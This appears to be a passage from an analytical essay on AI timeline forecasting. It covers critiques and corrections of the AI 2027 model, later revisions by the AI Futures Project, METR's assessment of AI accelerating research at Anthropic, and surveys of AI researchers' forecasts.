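The most detailed objections came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal used the equation for the faster curve to calculate the horizon in 2030 and got a complex number, because the curve reaches infinity before then. The simulation stopped at the threshold and so never reached that point, but titotal argued that such an odd curve needed strong evidence before anyone gave it 40% or more of the probability.

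One argument given for the curve, that companies now released models sooner after training them, is a reason to expect a slower trend. If so, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was.

A related objection was that the initial time horizon hardly affected the forecast. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the faster curve, they delay Lifland's threshold by only eight months. The median, however, moved to 2035 because about half the runs used other curves.

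titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was already going about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. With the assumed speed-ups included, the faster curve fitted METR's past measurements badly. In the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand.

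METR had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal showed that these were too few to determine which curve to extrapolate. Two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted the points almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Other defensible curves reached Lifland's threshold anywhere from 2026 to 2035, and one that levelled off never reached it. titotal concluded that people should not make life decisions based on such a model.

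### What the authors conceded

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 in response to comments, mainly from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change was to account for the increasing research effort that further software improvements require. That change alone moved the time-horizon median 13 months later.

In a reply in late 2025, the authors accepted several of titotal's points. They dropped the argument about release dates and agreed that the RE-Bench step had served little purpose. They also admitted that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trend had not come from the model and contained a bug of its own.

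The backward test had exposed a more important mistake. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's version, by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. The code set the multiplier at the halfway point to the geometric mean of these two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the parts above 1. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5 is 0.87, so the multiplier should have been 1.87. The bug had made the median forecast about nine months too early, and fixing it also brought the faster curve much closer to past data. The authors called the close fit partly luck, since they had not tested it before publication.

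Together, the corrections moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

However, they kept the faster curve and said they should have given it more weight. They answered the nanosecond test by arguing that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. A forecaster who starts from a much weaker AI should therefore start with a much longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later.

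That is a fair answer about the starting point, but it doesn't help with the threshold. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, raising the threshold from ten years to a million years still adds only seven months. The answer also doesn't support the choice of 10%. When Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without first checking what his estimates implied, the curve proved too aggressive at short task lengths compared with long ones. The forecasters found no better curve that was as simple, so they kept it and lowered the central rate to 8%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that small change delays the date at which task length becomes infinite by 11 months.

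They replied that people can't make life decisions without assuming something about timelines. Someone who starts a long training course is already assuming that AI won't soon make it worthless, and they thought an explicit model with known flaws was a better guide than intuition alone. They agreed with titotal's recommendation to make plans that would hold up in very different futures, but wanted those futures to include an early arrival of advanced AI.

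### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model*, which still uses METR's trend to estimate when coding will be automated but ties time horizons to effective compute rather than calendar time. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, horizons therefore grow more slowly if companies buy chips more slowly, but in this model they also grow faster if AI systems speed up software research.

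After the Automated Coder, the model tracks "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI has replaced human researchers, the outcome depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. Better taste produces more progress per experiment, but new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's central inputs and no extra computing power, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so progress slows. In 38% of the runs, each doubling takes less time than the last, so improvements in taste alone are enough to make progress accelerate.

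With Lifland's central inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model did. About two years of the difference came from assuming that AI gives less help before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in companies' chips and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and updated inputs for the time-horizon trend each added about a year. The model's developers said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new data had.

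The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland's version put the Automated Coder in late 2030, but Lifland moved the date to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range. The dates still depended heavily on the choice of curve. Replacing the faster-than-exponential trend with a plain exponential moved Kokotajlo's date five years later, to 2034, but an exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

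### From time horizons to uplift

The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), instead gave several reasons for expecting the Automated Coder sooner. METR's revised tasks and newly tested models pointed to faster growth, so Kokotajlo shortened his central doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. With a constant doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

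By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were looking for a replacement for time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they objected that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how much faster than exponential the trend should be, and the answer could change the forecast date enormously.

They came to prefer coding uplift as their measure, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's central inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months from August 2026. Changing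 one input at a time gives these dates.

| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central values | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | April 2030 |

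The threshold now matters much less, which was the main reason for the change, but the present value has become the weak point. Forecasters could measure the starting point when they used time horizons, but here they must guess it, although they have a better idea of the end point. Kokotajlo considered present values between 1.04 and 4, and the choice within that range can move the date by more than two and a half years.

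The full model uses more than these three inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, it lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more coding tasks, accounts for changes in computing power and staff, and calculates the uplift at the milestone instead of assuming it.

The third measure is AI companies' revenue. The simplest forecast started from combined revenue of about $20 billion and assumed it would keep growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that much of the revenue came from companies' trial projects and from spending that suppliers had financed. Another reader noted that competition could hold revenue down however capable the models became.

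Lifland and colleagues found that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which they considered somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and the forecasts share the later stages of the model.

| Median for the Automated Coder | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
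|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead's August median was January 2029. All three forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues, which drew on evidence from inside Anthropic, was for an even earlier date.

### What the models add

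Extending a trend line also takes judgement, but much of it goes unstated. Anyone who extends METR's line to a month of work assumes that combined progress from chips, staff and algorithms will continue at its past rate, that AI's own help will not change the pace, and that a month is the right threshold. A model turns each of these assumptions into a number that other people can change. It can also show which ones most affect the forecast. On the *AI 2027* curve, the choice of threshold made little difference, but the rate at which doublings shortened deserved far more attention than it got.

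There is less reason to think the extra detail makes the dates more accurate. When Nagy and colleagues tested forecasting rules on past technologies, the more complicated rule fitted old data well but predicted badly. The AI models have many more inputs than those rules and far less data to check them against. Their medians have also been unstable. The December 2025 model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old time-horizon method's median date. Months later, the same group moved its Automated Coder dates one and a half to two years earlier because of new data and judgements.

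Some published figures suggest more precision than the forecasts have. Lifland's August forecast has a median of January 2030 and an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070, and specifying months is meaningless when the range spans 43 years. The ranges have been more useful than the medians. Lifland's original time-horizon range ran from October 2025 to 2039, wide enough to include the new model's estimate of December 2031.

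Publishing the models also made it possible to find their errors. titotal could run the *AI 2027* model backwards because its code was public, and Crox could update Davidson's because its inputs were explicit. An executive's remark that AGI is a few years away can't be checked in this way. However, corrections don't reach everyone who saw the original. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks, and the note about the nine-month bug appeared eight months later in a technical supplement.

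A forecast can avoid much of the false precision by giving dates under the main competing assumptions alongside the overall median. For Kokotajlo's version of the December 2025 model, those dates would have been late 2029 if doublings keep getting easier and 2034 if they don't. Readers could then see what the forecast depends on and which future measurements should change it.

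## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research, and evidence the public cannot see

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast depended on how much AI already speeds up programmers, which its members had to guess. This matters to anyone extending a past trend, because if AI is speeding up its own development, progress will be faster than the trend implies. Four years of progress at the old pace would take two years at twice that pace, or about 15 months if the pace started at twice the old one and kept doubling every year.

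AI companies hold most of the evidence. They can see how fast their unreleased models are improving and how much computing power their experiments use. In 2026 some of this evidence reached outsiders, though often as a conclusion without the data behind it.

### Asking staff and counting code

The easiest method is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 METR survey, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, though METR doubted that the true gain was so large.

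The answer depends on how people interpret the question. Suppose AI lets a researcher build a charting tool in one hour instead of ten, but nobody would have built it by hand. The researcher did that task ten times as fast, yet the tool may add little to the value of the week's work. METR therefore separates uplift on old tasks, on new tasks, and in value.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for a reported fourfold productivity gain. Under that meaning, the AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

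Surveys inside companies have other weaknesses. METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic used in its February risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Companies can count output instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that researchers' output must still have more than doubled, provided that each new line is as good as the old ones and no wordier. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed, and this is a strong assumption, because AI can easily produce long-winded code.

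### Trials

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that measured how long experienced open-source developers took to do some tasks with AI tools and others without. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report a 20% slowdown with AI in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest.

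METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Some developers told METR that they had started choosing tasks that suited AI.

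A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which all participants tried to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

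This gain comes from replacing one model with another, so the total uplift on this task would be 1.8 times whatever Opus 4.6 already provided. It was also measured on a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind AI does best. But repeating the comparison with each new model would show how fast uplift is growing, even if the initial uplift were unknown.

### Capability scores

A researcher who codes five times as fast may still spend days waiting for experiments to finish. Analysts check whether models are improving faster by comparing the recent growth of a capability score with its earlier growth. But this growth can speed up for many reasons. In April 2026, Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it had found to reasoning models, which isn't evidence that AI was doing the research.

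An industry's total revenue growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found this pattern among leading AI companies. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share of revenue did.

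### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw results for unreleased models, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

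METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports some disagreement within the team.

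The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another possibility METR raises is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

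The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. The data on released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in pace before or after it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Outsiders therefore can't confirm the acceleration by testing the models they have.

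METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

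### Weighing a conclusion without its evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

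METR says Anthropic wanted to keep out confidential details that could help its rivals develop AI faster. This is a serious reason, because knowing which changes to training worked best could save a rival months of experiments, and people who fear a race between AI companies also have reason to keep that knowledge private. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in what investors and competitors learned.

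The critics' case for disclosure draws on what Anthropic published in August. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

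The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed if the pace doubles from its fastest sustained level before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for the investigation. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

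Readers have some reason to trust METR's judgement. It had already called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, and by Mowshowitz's account its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising the redactions. Its dependence on that access is also a reason for caution, and METR says that much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check METR's reading of that evidence the way titotal checked the *AI 2027* model.

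METR's two main estimates therefore deserve different weight. The published index results support some acceleration fairly well, but they support a full doubling less firmly because the all-developer figure is 1.4. The 80% share is a guess, and most of the evidence behind it is not public. A second evaluator with the same access could test both estimates without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, that it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations.

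### From a doubled pace to a forecast of 2027

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure follows if algorithms normally supply two-thirds of the growth, and the higher if they supply half.

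Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and experimental compute, which Cotra assumes matter about equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its earlier trend, speeding up algorithmic progress by a given factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, allowing for doubt about how much of the acceleration AI caused, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Sustaining the faster pace requires still more because the easy ideas run out sooner, so Cotra estimates that perhaps 10 times as much labour is needed today. Anthropic's staff had informally reported an uplift of about 12 times. Better models would speed up researchers further, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

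Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's assessment and named the assessment as the biggest single influence on it. They took the assessment to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. The index gives a similar figure of 1.72, which is 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Applying the same share to METR's wider range would put the speedup from AI between about 1.2 and 2.6 times.

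In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The forecasters tried several methods, and by November all of them thought one would likely arrive during 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
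| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look because the methods behind them rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. If the company's recent progress is unusual, or if METR has misread its cause, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

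The February date depends most directly on the 1.7 speed-up. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, so the method keeps only a small minority of the model's runs. Forecasters should often move only part of the way toward a surprising measurement. Suppose METR's findings were ten times as likely with a true speed-up of at least 1.7 as with a smaller one. Someone who started at 4% should then move to about 29%. The starting 4% may itself have come from a bad model, and Lifland and colleagues do think theirs went wrong somewhere. They also found that requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 pushed the date later, because it implied slower growth.

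### Tadepalli's objections

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) retreated from an earlier explainer that had largely endorsed METR's findings. One reason is that METR ruled out only *training* compute as a major cause, while Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more compute for experiments. Tadepalli thinks this extremely likely, since buying experimental compute is more worthwhile when researchers become more productive.

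Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. In this model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. This matters for Cotra's argument because the extra compute lowers the labour uplift needed to double overall progress. By a rough calculation, if algorithms normally supply two-thirds of the growth, the uplift needed is 5.3-fold with experimental compute on trend, but only threefold with twice as much. Both figures would be higher if new ideas are getting harder to find. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), a follow-up from 28 November, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after accounting for the extra compute.

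Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, without figures for how much the company used. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made researchers more productive, AI still caused the acceleration indirectly. But whether the acceleration came from extra compute matters for forecasts, because one that relies on compute growing faster than its trend will fade when the company can't buy enough chips.

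Tadepalli also doubts the reported uplift of 12, which came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji reactions. Making one person ten times as fast speeds up a project far more than hiring ten people, so a real speed-up of that size would be worth a very large number of staff. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

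OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 times, and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. These figures leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Tadepalli expects the true labour speed-up to be a little higher than 1.3.

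Tadepalli argues that even if METR is right about AI research, its findings aren't evidence that superintelligence will soon follow. Lifland and colleagues treat Top-Expert-Dominating AI as a further milestone that faster AI research would bring closer. Many people with longer timelines think that reaching it also requires data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's assessment doesn't address that disagreement, so it supports the group's 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher more than the 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

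Google DeepMind's progress also supports Tadepalli's view. Its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models narrowed the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models, even though its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research decided who led the field, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be weaker than its rivals'.

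### Other reactions in November 2026

People who had followed the companies' own statements had less reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz revised his views only slightly, noting that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who extended these figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and the share may rise more slowly once only the harder tasks are left.

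Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a much longer wait, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give roughly two to three times that chance to reaching a similar milestone a year sooner.

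## Surveys of AI researchers

The forecasters discussed so far are a small group of people who have thought about timelines for months or years. Surveys collect forecasts from hundreds or thousands of people who publish AI research, many of whom have hardly thought about timelines before. The survey dates are usually decades later than the AI Futures Project's, and officials and journalists often cite them as the view of the field.

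### From three numbers to a curve

The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and wrote to the roughly 20,000 whose contact details they could find. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply. The group also paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders.

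The survey had 2,778 participants. To keep it short, each person received only a random subset of the questions, so 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for the full automation of labour.

Each forecast consists of three numbers. Half the participants said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. A gamma curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and how far it stretches in time. For example, someone who answers 6, 20 and 47 years is matched closely by

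chance within t years = 1 − (1 + t/12) × e^(−t/12)

which gives 9%, 50% and 90% at those three points.

The last step is to average everyone's curves year by year. The example below uses three invented researchers whose curves have the same shape but different lengths.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Researcher B | 6 | 20 | 46 |
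| Researcher C | 32 | 100 | 232 |
| Average of the three curves | 5 | 22 | 145 |

The averaged curve reaches 50% at about the same time as researcher B's. But it can't reach 90% until researcher C is 70% sure, which takes 145 years. The long tail in a published survey curve therefore reflects disagreement between researchers as well as each researcher's own uncertainty.

In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) instead took the median, across all respondents, of each of the two numbers that set a curve. In the example, this would give researcher B's curve. They cite evidence that this method produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to extreme answers. In their own data, it made the curve steeper but hardly moved the 50% date.

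The choice mattered more in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 answers. Switching from means to medians changed the combined curve a lot, though the reanalysis expresses very low confidence that the switch is an improvement. Replacing the gamma curve with more flexible ones made almost no difference. But the gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

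### The dates since 1972

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972 on when computers would show "intelligence at adult human level". Half a century later, Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 such surveys, none with a combined forecast date before 2030. The table gives the date by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of human-level AI or HLMI.

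| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, conference attendees | 35 | 41% | 2050 |
| 2012–2013, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 296 | 20% | 2060 |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The results of early surveys depended heavily on whom the organisers invited. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the Müller and Bostrom survey, combined four groups. People who had attended AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, while a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. People who attend AGI conferences probably find AGI more plausible than most of their colleagues do. Since 2016 the large surveys have invited everyone who published at particular venues, so organisers no longer choose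 respondents individually.

The definitions also changed, with surprisingly little effect on the forecasts. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much lower bar than HLMI, which Grace had asked about in 2016. The 2019 forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey when recalculated by the same method.

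Respondents may have paid little attention to the definition. Or researchers may have become more pessimistic between the two surveys, which would hide the effect of the easier milestone. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation when they surveyed the 2016 respondents again using the original definition. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the forecast date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, though, the shift could easily be due to chance.

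The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

The survey also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For the 32 tasks included in both years, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Yet respondents moved the date for AI doing *every* task 13 years earlier. The difference could be explained by harder tasks that the survey didn't list, but it looks more like a change in respondents' general feeling about AI than a sum of revised estimates.

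AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in 2026. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences took part. The questions are almost identical each time. One is about famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and the answer researchers gave can already be checked against events.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

In the 2023 survey, the even-odds date was 2047 for HLMI, which covers every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 69 years later.

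The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey, so it wasn't a fluke of one survey. Differences between respondents can't explain it either, because the questions were assigned at random.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation differ, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume no major disruption to science. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Automation may seem harder when people think about a surgeon than when they think about "tasks". Some respondents may also have forecast when businesses would use the machines, although both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

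That last misreading is easy to make. In their review of AI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's full-automation date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If reviewers read it that way, busy researchers filling in a questionnaire probably did too.

One response is to treat the two questions as noisy versions of a single question and pool the answers. AI Impacts' reanalysis did this, along with other changes to the method, and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The survey's best-known result is a 50% chance by 2047, so the reanalysis gives less than half that probability for almost the same year. AI Impacts is only moderately confident that pooling is right. If respondents did think of adoption when they read "occupations", the pooled curve mixes forecasts of two different events.

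Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, people who gave a year for each probability reached 50% for HLMI in 2040, after 17 years. People who gave a probability for each year reached it in 2057, after 34 years. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, when asking for years made timelines 57% shorter. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight, which produces the combined date of 2047.

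The framing of the question affects how far away the forecast date is much more than whether that date moves earlier or later between surveys. Each survey since 2016 has used both framings, so the wording can't explain why the date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the framing that gave the later date in 2023 put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 answer.

### The people who don't answer

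About 85% of the people invited to the 2023 survey didn't take part. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the result is biased, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. The 2023 curve has a thinner error band than the 2022 one because the survey went to more people, which reduces the uncertainty about the respondents' average view, so the thinner band doesn't mean that researchers have come to agree.

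A response rate of 15% is normal for this kind of survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and predicts a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of researchers' attitudes to AI had about 50% more respondents than the 2023 survey, but a response rate of only 4%.

The group also compared respondents with people who didn't respond. Invitees who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their underrepresentation makes the published date slightly too late. If half of all invitees had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents, and correcting for the missing 8 percentage points would make the date roughly a year earlier, which is a tiny change compared with the effects of wording.

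It is harder to check whether a survey's respondents are representative in their opinions than in their demographics. People who worry about human-level AI may be more likely to reply than those who find the idea silly. AI Impacts has good evidence against this bias for the risk questions. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group. Few people dropped out after seeing the questions, since 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. But the first check covers risk, not dates, so it doesn't rule out that people with short timelines reply more often.

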